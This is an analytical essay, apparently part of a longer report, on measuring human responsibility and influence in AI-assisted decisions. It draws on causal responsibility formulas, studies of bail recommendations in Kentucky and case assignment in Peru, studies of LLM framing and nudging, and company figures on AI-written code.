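To find out what would have happened if the copier had acted otherwise, an investigator replaces the copier's equation with the fixed value "approve" and leaves the other equations alone. The outcome changes to a payment. The applicant's income and the recommendation stay the same because they come earlier in the list. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) illustrates this with a barometer. Low air pressure lowers the reading, but pushing the reading up does not raise the pressure.

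Courts use much the same reasoning in injury cases. Under the "but-for" test, an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without the act. The copier's click passes this test, and so does the AI's recommendation, because a different recommendation would have changed the copier's decision. If the independent reviewer had refused the same applicant after overlooking the letter, the recommendation would not have been a cause, because it does not appear in that reviewer's equation.

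### How close a vote was to being decisive

The but-for test fails when more people contribute to an outcome than were needed. Suppose a panel of three officials decides by majority whether to accept the AI's recommendation, and accepts it 3–0. Changing any one vote would still leave a 2–1 majority for accepting, so by this test nobody caused the decision.

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, solve this by counting how many other things would have to change before the person's act became decisive:

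degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of such changes. The degree is 0 if the act was not a cause. On the 3–0 panel, one other member would have to switch before a given member's vote decided the result, so k is 1 and each member's degree is 1/2. If the panel had split 2–1, each majority member's degree would be 1 and the dissenter's would be 0.

A member's degree of responsibility depends on the voting rule as well as the votes. If the recommendation took effect only when all three accepted it, each member of the 3–0 panel would have a degree of 1. If one acceptance were enough, both of the others would have to switch before any one member's vote became decisive, so each member would have a degree of 1/3.

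The three halves add up to 1.5, so these degrees are not shares of a whole. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, and note that a voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both have a degree of 1. They point out that American injury law often does not reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility because another also caused the harm, so a panel member could not count on paying only half the damages. Researchers who want shares that add up to the whole often use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each person adds over every order in which people could join the group. It would give each panel member a third. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) builds its framework on this method.

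There is some evidence that Chockler and Halpern's measure matches how people assign responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which participants played a triangle-counting game in groups and then rated each player's responsibility for the result. A version of the measure predicted the ratings better than a simple counterfactual test did.

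The degree of responsibility also depends on how the investigator builds the model. The figure of 1/2 assumes that the three officials vote separately. If one of them always votes with the chair, changing the chair's vote changes two votes, so the chair's degree rises to 1, although the minutes still record 3–0. If all three copy the AI, the recommendation has a degree of 1 and each member still has 1/2. Halpern and Hitchcock argue that the choice of variables is partly subjective, although whether the equations are correct is a matter of fact. A traffic engineer may blame a crash on the road design and a sociologist may blame the nearby pub, and a causal model can represent either explanation. A lawyer who relies on a causal model in court therefore has to justify the variables it includes.

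### What the person knew and what it would have cost

The degree of responsibility does not depend on what the person believed. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a second measure, the degree of blame, which averages responsibility over the situations the person thought possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

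Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare what the person did with each thing the person could have done instead:

δ = max(0, P(bad outcome | action taken) − P(bad outcome | alternative))

blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

The probabilities are those the person held before acting. The extra cost is 0 if the alternative was no more costly. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less cost counts as an excuse. The discount covers cases like Bob's. He could have saved Tom's life only by giving up his own, and few people would blame him for not doing so. The overall degree is the highest figure for any alternative.

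Suppose the copier receives a recommendation to refuse and knows the office's error rates. The AI recommends 500 refusals, of which 50 are wrong. Someone who read the files as well as the independent reviewer does would correct 30 of those and wrongly approve 10 other applicants.

| Action | Chance of refusing someone who qualifies | Chance of any wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse without reading | 10% | 10% |
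| Read the file, then decide | 4% | 6% |
| Approve without reading | 0% | 90% |

If the bad outcome is any wrong decision, reading the file would have cut its probability from 10% to 6%, so δ is 0.04. If reading takes 20 minutes and the office sets N at 60 minutes, the copier's blameworthiness is 0.04 × (60 − 20)/60, or about 0.027.

But if the bad outcome is only the refusal of someone who qualifies, the alternative that gives the highest blameworthiness is to approve without reading. That takes no extra time and cuts the chance of a wrongful refusal from 10% to zero, so blameworthiness is 0.10. The office would then blame the copier more for not approving blindly than for not reading. Anyone using the formula has to define the bad outcome broadly enough to include the harm the alternatives would do, or count that harm as a cost.

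Blameworthiness also depends on which probabilities are used. A copier who sincerely believed that the AI never made mistakes would have a blameworthiness of 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would not always use the person's actual beliefs, however. For a doctor who prescribes a fatal drug without reading the warnings sent to him, they argue for using the probabilities he would have held if he had read them. The same reasoning would apply to the copier if the manager had circulated the AI's error rate.

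Every member of a group can also score 0 for blameworthiness. This happens in the 3–0 panel if each member was certain that the other two would accept, because no member's vote then changed the chance of acceptance. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case of fishermen who each expect the others to overfish, and suggest first judging the group as if it were one person. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, calls it unacceptable that nobody should be responsible in such cases. On his definition, people who could not have made the outcome less likely are still responsible if they could have made it less likely that they caused it. Each panel member could have done so by voting to reject. His degree of responsibility is the amount by which a person could have reduced the probability of the outcome, plus α times the amount by which they could have reduced the probability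 of causing it. For each panel member these amounts are 0 and 1, so the degree is α, whose value Beckers leaves open.

### A framework for people and AI together

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, adapt the blameworthiness formula to systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. The action they assess is an organisation's choice to use such a system instead of people alone:

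blameworthiness = γ × max(0, P(error | AI and people) − P(error | people alone))

The discount γ is at most 1 and accounts for the money or time the system saves. The same calculation for the benefits office, with γ omitted, depends on what the copier would do without the AI. The AI and the copier together make errors in 10% of cases. If the copier alone would match the independent reviewer's 6% error rate, blameworthiness is 0.04. If the copier alone would decide by tossing a coin, blameworthiness is 0, because the office does better with the AI.

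Qi and colleagues then call an individual error avoidable if the person would have been right deciding alone, and inevitable otherwise. The last column gives the counts of each from their test on chest X-rays.

| Kind of error | Who is responsible | Errors in the X-ray test |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitable, and the AI flagged the case | The person | 2 |
| Inevitable, and the AI did not flag the case | The AI and the designers of the flagging rule | 83 |
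| Avoidable | The AI and the designers of the flagging rule | 73 |

Flagging the 83 cases would have made no difference, because the person would have got them wrong too. Qi and colleagues still hold the AI and the designers responsible, because they judge the AI by the knowledge it ought to have, which they call its expected "epistemic level". This is a standard of conduct and has no numerical scale. It requires that an AI always allow for the possibility that a person could help.

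In the X-ray test, a stronger image-recognition model stood in for the doctor and a weaker one for the AI. The test used the F1 score, which combines the share of pneumonia diagnoses that are right with the share of pneumonia cases found. The stand-in doctor scored 0.896 alone and 0.831 with the AI, and Qi and colleagues treat the drop of 0.065 as the blameworthiness of adopting the system. By their rules, the AI and the designers were responsible for 156 of the 158 errors, although the stand-in doctor would have made 85 of them working alone.

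In Qi and colleagues' other test, GPT-4 replaced one of two people grading school essays. They measured agreement with the correct scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The person and GPT-4 together scored 0.478, so the researchers put blameworthiness at 1 − 0.478 = 0.522. But the correct score was normally the sum of the two human grades, so two people would have scored close to 1 by definition. The 0.522 therefore reflects how much GPT-4's grades differed from those of the person it replaced, regardless of which graded better. Kappa and F1 are also not probabilities of error, so neither test calculates exactly what the formula defines.

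The copier does not fit this framework because Qi and colleagues assume that a person who receives a flagged case decides it as they would have alone. Suppose a copier could have judged the carer's application correctly but refuses it on the AI's advice. The error is avoidable, so the table makes the AI and the designers responsible for not sending the file to a person, even though the copier already had it. The conclusion mentions that a person might be responsible for some avoidable errors, but the paper's rules do not provide for this.

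According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance*, the UK regulator's 2026 draft does not count designing a system as meaningful human involvement, because designers finish their work before any real decision is made and cannot directly influence a specific outcome. Under Qi and colleagues' rules, designers could still be answerable for an error in a case they never reviewed.

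### When nobody can know what would have happened

The equations for the carer's refusal are certain, but those for a patient's recovery are not. Suppose half of all patients die under each of two treatments. The hospital's records would look the same whether the other treatment would have saved every patient who died or none of them. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) stress in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* that observations alone cannot answer such questions, so researchers have to add assumptions about how chance works.

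With assumptions of this kind, they simulated a clinician who supervises an AI that recommends treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In one failed treatment, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. They estimate that overriding the AI and giving vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, would have had an 82% chance of success. About 54% of this effect came through changes in the patient's condition, and 46% through what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards.

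Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician new to the AI might not be expected to predict its later recommendations. The clinician would then bear 73.5% of the blame, because the other 26.5% of the effect ran through the AI's responses. This example only illustrates how to divide blame, since it rests on a simulated patient and a judgment about what clinicians should foresee.

They also varied how much the clinician trusted the AI. As trust rose, less of the effect of changing an earlier action passed through the clinician's later decisions, and with complete trust none did.

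### Power over one outcome and influence over many

When the copier refuses the carer, k is 0, because approving would have been enough to get her paid. The copier therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the refusal. But every reviewer in the benefits office has the same degree of responsibility for every decision they make, since they could have chosen the other option.

All three reviewers had the power to change all 1,000 outcomes, but the copier changed none and the other two changed 80 each. Power depends on what would happen if a person acted differently, however unlikely that is, while influence depends on how the person actually decides. The degree of responsibility measures power, so it is the same for all three reviewers.

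A more detailed causal model, with the reviewer's own opinion of the application as an extra variable, would distinguish the copier, the independent reviewer and the random overrider. The copier's click has a degree of responsibility of 1, but the copier's opinion has a degree of 0 because the opinion does not appear in the equation for the decision. For the independent reviewer, both the click and the opinion have a degree of 1. The random overrider's opinion has a degree of 0, because overriding depends on a chance event instead. But we can't tell from an ordinary log which equation describes a given reviewer.

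A person can have the power to prevent an outcome without being at fault for it. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) counts people as responsible for an outcome if they could have taken an action that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. In the paper's example, a driver brakes for a yellow light and a lorry hits him from behind. He could have driven on, so he is responsible in this sense, though few would call the crash his fault.

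To decide who must answer for a particular decision, such as the carer's refusal, an appeal body must first find out who had the power to prevent it, then what that person knew and how much effort checking would have taken. Power is also part of the legal test for human review. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* summarises EU regulators' guidance that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The copier has the authority but does not carry out the thorough assessment of all the relevant data that the guidance also calls for.

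A manager deciding whether human review is worth its cost needs to know how much reviewers influence outcomes, and so does a government that tells the public that people decide who gets benefits. The copier's 1,000 chances to intervene don't show influence, because removing the copier would not change any payment. An appeal body could rightly hold the copier responsible for refusing the carer, while the manager could conclude from the same record that the office had no working human review.

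## Human influence through cut-offs, case lists and framing

Even when the copier accepts every recommendation, people have helped to decide who gets paid by leaving carers' letters out of the AI's formula and setting the cut-off between refusing and approving. Override rates, weights of advice and catch rates measure only what happens after the recommendation, so they count these earlier human choices as the AI's.

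### Counting the outcomes that a cut-off changes

One way to measure the influence of an earlier choice is to change it, hold everything else fixed and count the outcomes that change. Suppose the manager of the benefits office lowers the cut-off, 150 of the AI's 500 recommendations to refuse become recommendations to approve, and 30 of those 150 applicants qualify.

| Reviewer | Extra approvals | Correct decisions before | Correct decisions after |
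|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 150 | 900 | 810 |
| Random overrider | 126 | 836 | 760 |
| Independent reviewer | 0 | 940 | 940 |
| Guesser | 0 | 500 | 500 |

The random overrider approved about 12 of the 150 applicants under the old cut-off and approves about 138 under the new one. The manager's choice of cut-off determines all 150 outcomes if the copier reviews the files, and none if the independent reviewer or the guesser does. A count of zero therefore does not prove that anyone is judging the files.

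The count does not measure whether the change was a good idea. Under the copier, 30 more qualified applicants get their money, but so do 120 people who do not qualify, and accuracy falls from 90% to 81%. The manager could still defend the new cut-off by arguing that a wrongful refusal is more than four times as bad as a wrongful payment.

The office can find the 150 changed recommendations by rerunning the formula on old files. To learn how many outcomes change, it has to show the new recommendations to real reviewers, for example on a random half of the files. Kentucky's legislature unintentionally ran something close to this experiment in 2011.

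### Kentucky's bail recommendation

Kentucky's Pretrial Services agency scored defendants from 0 to 24 using twelve yes-or-no questions. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and having no verified local address added 2. Within 24 hours of booking, an officer phoned a judge and described the case. The officer could also say whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but did not give the exact total. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to put up money to leave jail.

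A new state law that took effect on 8 June 2011 recommended release without money bail for low and moderate scores, and made no recommendation for high ones. The scoring method stayed the same. A judge who disagreed only had to give the officer a reason, and "flight risk" was enough.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. If recommendations matter only because judges learn from them how risky someone is, the law should have changed nothing, since judges could already hear the risk level.

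Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, before and after the law, using more than 130,000 initial bail decisions up to June 2013. Relative to the high-risk group, the low- and moderate-risk group's rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a starting rate of 31%.

Albright then looked only at defendants close to the cut-off. Someone who scores 13 is about as risky as someone who scores 14, but only the first gets a recommendation. Judges also hear "moderate" for the first and "high" for the second, and defendants who score 14 are more likely to have a felony conviction. These differences existed before the law too, so Albright subtracted the gap between the two groups before the law from the gap after it. The table also shows the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides.

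| Boundary | Gap in release without money bail, before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | +6.2 points |
| Low to moderate (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | +2.0 points |

Part of the 6.2 points might not be due to the recommendation. The law also made judges consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have started hearing "moderate" and "high" only then. At the lower boundary, the gap before the law was 80% of the gap after it. Albright infers that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases, and calculates that the other 20% could account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points. That leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points. Of defendants who scored 14, 16% got release without money bail, so the recommendation raised the rate by 30–40% for cases near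 the cut-off.

The data begin less than three months before the law, so the earlier gaps are imprecise and the 80% is rough. But Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from the label "low risk", yet their rate still rose by about 15 points, from 66%.

Judges who always followed the recommendation would have released every low- and moderate-risk defendant without money bail, and the share released this way would have risen by 69 percentage points instead of 15. The legislature therefore got a little over a fifth of the change it would have seen if judges had always followed the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac found that the median judge in Kentucky overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

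The law had even less effect on who was released before trial. According to Stevenson and Doleac, full compliance would have raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released by 37 percentage points. The share rose by four, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its old level. Presumably, some of the defendants who no longer had to pay would have found the money anyway. A cut-off can therefore change many decisions but few outcomes, so an office that uses this measure has to choose which to count.

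### Who chose 14, and why judges moved

Pretrial Services and the legislature together determined the cut-off. The agency built the score and its three bands, and the legislature decided that the recommendation should cover both low and moderate risk. It passed the bill in February 2011. On 18 March, before the law took effect, the agency introduced a revised score that changed several point values and moved the start of the high band from 13 to 14. This technical revision, made after lawmakers had voted, therefore affected who would get the recommendation.

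The legislature's choice of cut-off was a policy decision that no prediction could settle. About 90% of defendants scored below the cut-off of 14, but judges had been releasing only 32% without money bail. Albright calculates that a recommendation in line with existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. With a cut-off of 2, the same scores would have produced recommendations stricter than existing practice. The state chose the higher cut-off because it wanted to reduce its jail population.

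Albright's explanation for the judges' response is that the recommendation made one kind of mistake cheaper. Everyone can see when a release ends in a new arrest, but nobody can see when bail was needless, as in Dane County. In Albright's model, a judge demands money bail when

chance of misconduct × cost to the judge of a visible mistake > chance that the defendant stays in jail × cost to the judge of detaining someone

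Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released and a 40% chance of staying in jail if the judge sets money bail. If the judge gives a visible mistake a weight of 10 and a detention a weight of 4, the expected loss is 2.0 from release and 1.6 from money bail, so the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation to release lowers the weight of a visible mistake to 7, the expected loss from release falls to 1.4, and the judge releases the defendant even though the judge's view of the risk hasn't changed.

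In McKay (2025), *Who decides?*, Albright told the Minneapolis Fed's magazine that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature." As anecdotal support, Albright cites reports that New York judges routinely said they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, and that a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal after a low bail that went against a risk assessment.

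The Kentucky data fit this explanation but do not rule out others, because nobody measured how much blame judges expected. Judges may instead have thought they ought to respect a statute, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason, and either would produce the same pattern. A recommendation from a legislature may also carry more weight than one from a software supplier, so the 30–40% may not apply to other tools.

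In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that the recommendation raised release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law, judges had treated Black and white defendants with similar scores much alike. Black defendants had higher scores on average, so they would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail if judges had followed every recommendation. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

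Most of this difference arose between judges. When Albright's analysis allowed each judge to respond to the law differently, the racial gap in the effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges responded about 4 points less for every 10-point increase in the share of their defendants who were Black. Albright suggests that judges may feel less protected from criticism in racially mixed places, but the pattern is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for whether a county is rural. The cut-off was identical across the state, but it had about half the effect on one racial group that it had on the other because judges were free to ignore it.

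### Who gets which case in Peru

The manager of the benefits office also affects outcomes by deciding which caseworker reviews which files. Sending files with difficult residency questions to the caseworker who knows the residency rules prevents some errors before the review starts. Someone reading the log would credit that caseworker or the AI, not the manager.

In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) measured this kind of contribution at OEFA, Peru's environmental enforcement agency. Its legal analysts handle cases against companies suspected of breaking environmental rules. A case expires unless they finish it within nine months of notifying the company of the charges, with one possible extension of up to three months. Team leaders traditionally assigned cases to analysts. In 2023 the agency developed an algorithm to do it, using each case's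 complexity, its legal deadline and the number of days each stage should take.

In an experiment covering 1,405 cases, Ferreira and Cermeño León randomly assigned 56 of 95 analysts to work from the algorithm's lists and the other 39 to work from lists that managers made. The algorithm first produced lists for all 95. The agency then erased the lists of the 39 and asked managers to divide the same cases among them as they saw fit. The two groups therefore had similar cases and analysts, and differed mainly in whether the algorithm or managers had matched cases to analysts.

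By the end of 2023, analysts with managers' lists had finished 44% of their cases, and those with the algorithm's lists had finished 38%. After adjustment for differences between cases and analysts, the gap was 5 percentage points. This gap estimates the managers' contribution, meaning what the agency lost when it replaced their choices and kept the rest of the process. The data are consistent with anything from no effect to about 10 points, and a test that reshuffled the random assignment gave a p-value of 0.07.

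An auditor who read only the final decisions would have missed the managers' influence on which cases were decided in time. The managers' names would not be on those decisions, and among finished cases Ferreira and Cermeño León found no detectable difference in how often companies were penalized or in the size of the fines. Companies also appealed about equally often.

The managers' advantage seems to have come from matching experienced analysts with complex cases. On the managers' lists, analysts with more than the median five years of legal experience were 15 points more likely than others to get a complex case, compared with 3 points on the algorithm's lists. The algorithm did about 9 points worse than the managers on complex cases and about the same on simple ones, but this difference between complex and simple cases is only weakly significant, and another test in the paper did not find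 it.

Some of the managers' advantage may have come from timing. The agency ran the algorithm in June, before it had hired 34 of the analysts, so the lists could not account for their experience. The managers presumably knew who had joined by the time they assigned their cases. A later run might have done better, at least on facts the agency keeps on file, such as years of experience, but it would still have lacked information about who writes well or who is reliable under pressure.

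Two features of the experiment may have made the managers look better. They had only 39 analysts to consider instead of the whole staff, so they may have chosen more carefully than usual. The agency also dropped 7 of the managers' 46 lists and 2 of the algorithm's 58 after the random draw.

People also influenced the algorithm's lists. The agency set the analysts' capacity and the expected time for each stage, generated a hundred possible allocations and picked the one with the highest projected output. The experiment therefore compares many small decisions by team leaders with a few large ones by the people who set up the algorithm.

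Ferreira and Cermeño León also tested a much smaller intervention, putting suggested completion dates beside randomly chosen cases. Analysts were about 4 percentage points more likely to finish a case on time if it had a date, though almost all of this effect was in the managers' lists. Analysts may have just moved the dated cases ahead of the others, but even then, whoever put the dates on the spreadsheet influenced which companies got a decision that year.

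### Options and wording that an AI supplies

In Kentucky and Peru, people could lose influence when a decision was made but keep some through earlier choices. But an AI can also take over those earlier choices, for example by drafting the options a reviewer picks from.

In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave people 307 moral dilemmas, each with two options. The researchers also tested versions that added two options, a compromise and an alternative that changed the terms of the conflict. GPT-5 wrote the added options for 143 dilemmas and people wrote them for the other 164. Five participants judged each four-option dilemma, and the researchers used the majority vote.

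The vote went to one of GPT-5's options in 62.2% of the dilemmas for which it had written them, or about 89 of 143. Those options would not have been on the list without the AI. But half of the options were new, so people choosing at random would have picked a new one half the time. The figure for options written by people was similar, at 60.4%, so the longer list seems to have mattered more than who wrote it. The researchers had also screened GPT-5's suggestions.

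GPT-5 was far less even-handed as a judge. It chose an added option in 90.2% of the dilemmas where it had written the added options, and in 45.1% of those where people had written them. The two sets of dilemmas were different, which could explain part of the gap. But if an office let one model both draft the options and choose among them, the drafting might determine most of the choices.

A short list can mislead people even when it includes the best answer. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) analyses an AI assistant that shows a shopper two products, one of which is the best for that shopper. Comparing the two can still lead the shopper to pick the worse one.

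Wording can change choices even when the options stay the same. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, ran two experiments with a total of 529 people, who chose an instant coffee or a hotel from recommendations that matched their stated preferences. A language model wrote the explanation beside each recommendation. Some explanations mentioned only the person's preferences, and others added plain information about sustainability. The rest presented that information persuasively, either by framing it or by appealing to what other people choose.

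Plain information left choices essentially unchanged. Framing raised the share of people who chose a sustainable product to 69%, and the appeal to other people's choices raised it to 67%. Both increases were significant. Everyone picked from the recommended products, so an agreement rate would have been 100% in every group and would have missed the effect. People's opinions of the system were no better as a measure, because plain information improved their ratings of the explanations without changing what they chose.

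The wording of the explanations changed what many shoppers chose, in a direction picked by the person who wrote the model's instructions. Halimeh and colleagues argue that the explanations preserve autonomy because they leave the options unchanged, but that is true only of each shopper's freedom to choose.

An AI can shift people's priorities even when nobody has chosen which way to shift them. In Rahman, Sadek and Desai's *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 American adults wrote advice for strangers facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to help people think, without recommending anything or arguing for any value. The control group read a fixed list of considerations that the same three models had produced.

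The people who had chatted gave more weight afterwards to personal values, such as achievement, relative to social ones than the control group did. The shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, which is small to medium, and it had almost disappeared by the next task. Their written advice also kept words and ideas from the chat. The weight-of-advice measure could not capture any of this because there was no advice to move towards. The experiment shows a change in priorities, but not how many people would have given different advice without the chat.

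In the benefits office, this problem may most often come from AI summaries. A caseworker who reads a summary in place of the file depends on which facts it includes and how it describes them. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared summaries with their sources and found that most of the models it tested changed the framing, for example from positive to neutral, in 14.5% to 16% of cases. A small model did so in 34.5%. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The office could check whether summaries affect decisions by giving the same files to caseworkers with and without the summary and counting the decisions that differ. This test would also detect an effect on the independent reviewer, who makes a first judgment before seeing the recommendation but may already have read the summary.

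### Can a few designers replace many reviewers?

Suppose ten reviewers copy an AI's recommendations on 10,000 applications, and their manager sets a new cut-off that changes 1,500 outcomes. Keeping the old cut-off but replacing the ten with reviewers who decide independently would change only 800. Measured by changed outcomes, the manager has more influence than the ten independent reviewers would have had, so people might conclude that the office has shifted human control to the manager without losing any.

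The two kinds of influence do different things, however.

| Change | Outcomes changed | Errors fixed | Errors created |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cut-off, ten copiers | 1,500 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Old cut-off, ten independent reviewers | 800 | 600 | 200 |

A better cut-off would improve the results in this table, but it could not distinguish between people with the same score, as the reviewers can. Moving the cut-off only changes how far down the AI's ranking the office goes. The carer who earns £1,100 has the same score as everyone else who earns £1,100, so if the office moves the cut-off to pay her, it also pays people who do not qualify.

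Designers can do more by changing the formula. Adding a question about caring would fix the error for every carer, including those whose letters a tired reviewer would have overlooked. This works when reviewers keep making the same correction and someone can write it down as a rule. It does not work for facts that appear in only one file, or for the kind of knowledge that Peru's managers seem to have had about their staff. Designers also need reviewers' overrides to learn which corrections to make, and reviewers who always copy the recommendation don't produce any.

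There is a good case for holding the people who set a cut-off responsible for it. Kentucky's legislators were elected, and they passed their recommendation as a public law. A cut-off is also easier to inspect than the habits of hundreds of judges. But few people outside the agency probably noticed when the start of the high-risk band moved from 13 to 14. Such a choice counts as human control only if someone knows that it is a choice and what it would change. An office could publish each cut-off with the name of the person who approved it and the number of recommendations that would change under the nearest alternative cut-offs. Laws on AI-assisted decisions, such as Colorado's, also have to settle how to treat thresholds and sets of options.

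Reviewers may be more willing to object to early choices than to later ones, just as developers seem more willing to object to Claude Code's plans than to its commands. An office might therefore get more from its reviewers by asking them to comment on a proposed cut-off than to approve another thousand files.

Reviewers who can refuse a recommendation also limit what designers can do. Kentucky's judges weakened a reform meant to keep people out of jail, and the same independence would have weakened the effect of a cut-off of 2. In an office of ten reviewers who just copied the recommendations, a manager under pressure to save money could raise the cut-off and stop 1,500 payments without anyone there objecting.

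## Counts of human input in AI-written code

Software engineers at AI companies increasingly tell an AI agent what they want and let it do most of the work. Outsiders want to know how much people still decide, because these companies use their AI to help build its successors. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute published in November 2026, people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

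The companies' own figures seem to conflict. At Google DeepMind, AI writes most of the production code, but people are still involved in nearly nine out of ten code changes.

### What Google and Anthropic counted

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for DeepMind, where AI wrote more than 75% of production code and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Agents made the rest alone, a share that rose from 7.5% in April 2026 to 11.9% in September.

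Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The article also compares Claude's choice of the next step in a research project with the researcher's choice. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Engadget).

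| Figure | Company | Unit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by AI | Google | Production code | Over 75% |
| Changes with human involvement | Google | Code changes | About 88% |
| Code written by Claude | Anthropic | Merged lines of code | Over 80% |
| Work led by Claude | Anthropic | Research and development work | 26% |
| Claude's next step better than the researcher's | Anthropic | Selected moments in research sessions | 64% where the researcher chose badly, about 20% where the researcher chose well |

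An authorship share is the share of code that AI wrote, and a touch rate is the share of changes in which a person took any part. Google's two figures are compatible because one change can count towards both. If an engineer types two sentences and an agent writes 400 lines, the authorship share counts 400 lines as AI-written and the touch rate counts one change with a person involved.

### What an authorship share leaves out

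AI's share of code can rise even if people write as much as before. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who still typed as many lines as in 2024 would have written an eighth of the new total, and Claude the other 87.5%. Anthropic's staff do write less code by hand (one employee had not written any for about five months), but the share alone doesn't show this.

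The share also depends on how wordy the AI is. If an engineer writes a 100-line fix and an agent adds 900 lines of tests, the AI's share is 90%. If the agent tests the same things in 300 lines, the share falls to 75%, even though the engineer's contribution is the same.

Anthropic traces at least 80% of the lines of code it counts to Claude. The remaining share is not a measure of how much people wrote, because Anthropic says that its tracing has gaps and that other software generated some of those lines automatically. The company's leaders have also given a higher figure, 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

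### What counts as a touch

It is unclear exactly what Google means by "steer or contribute". The 88% and the 11.9% add up to about 100%, so a change presumably belongs to the larger group if a person had any part in it. But the figures mean different things depending on whether making the original request counts as taking part.

If a one-line request like "fix the login bug" counts as steering, the 11.9% consists of changes that nobody specifically asked for, such as repairs that an agent makes on a schedule. If it doesn't, the 11.9% could also include every change that an engineer requested in one line and never looked at again.

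A single human input can decide a great deal. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety and left them to design all the experiments. The agents recovered 97% of the gap between a weak result and the best achievable one, compared with 23% for two researchers working for about a week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and those few choices determined the goal of the agents' 800 hours of work.

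A touch can also involve hardly any judgment. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes pull requests (proposed code changes) to Apache DataFusion, an open-source project Lamb helps maintain. The number waiting for a decision rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb thinks most of the new ones came from short prompts to coding agents, with little or no human review. Someone presumably typed each prompt, so the touch rate for these pull requests could be close to 100%.

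*PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that some open-source projects run "software factories", in which agents sort incoming requests, write the code and review it, and a person comes in only at the end to merge it. A reflexive click on the merge button would count as a touch, just as a developer's reflexive click to allow an agent's command counts as an approval.

Reviewers may not understand the code they merge. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and about 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in showing that review is a problem.

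A touch rate can also understate human input. Baltes (2026) points out in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* that engineers who review code in conversation with an agent leave no comments on the pull request. A researcher who counted comments would find no human input even if an engineer had spent an hour arguing with the agent about the design.

The touch rate also depends on the unit counted. An engineer might ask an agent to clean up a codebase, then read two of the 20 changes it submits. The touch rate would be 10% if the company counts changes and 100% if it counts tasks. Google's touch rate fell from 92.5% to 88.1% in five months, and some of that drop could be due to agents submitting smaller changes.

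### Whose next step was better

Anthropic's comparison of research choices tests whether the person's judgment was better than the AI's. It does not measure who wrote the code or how often people were involved.

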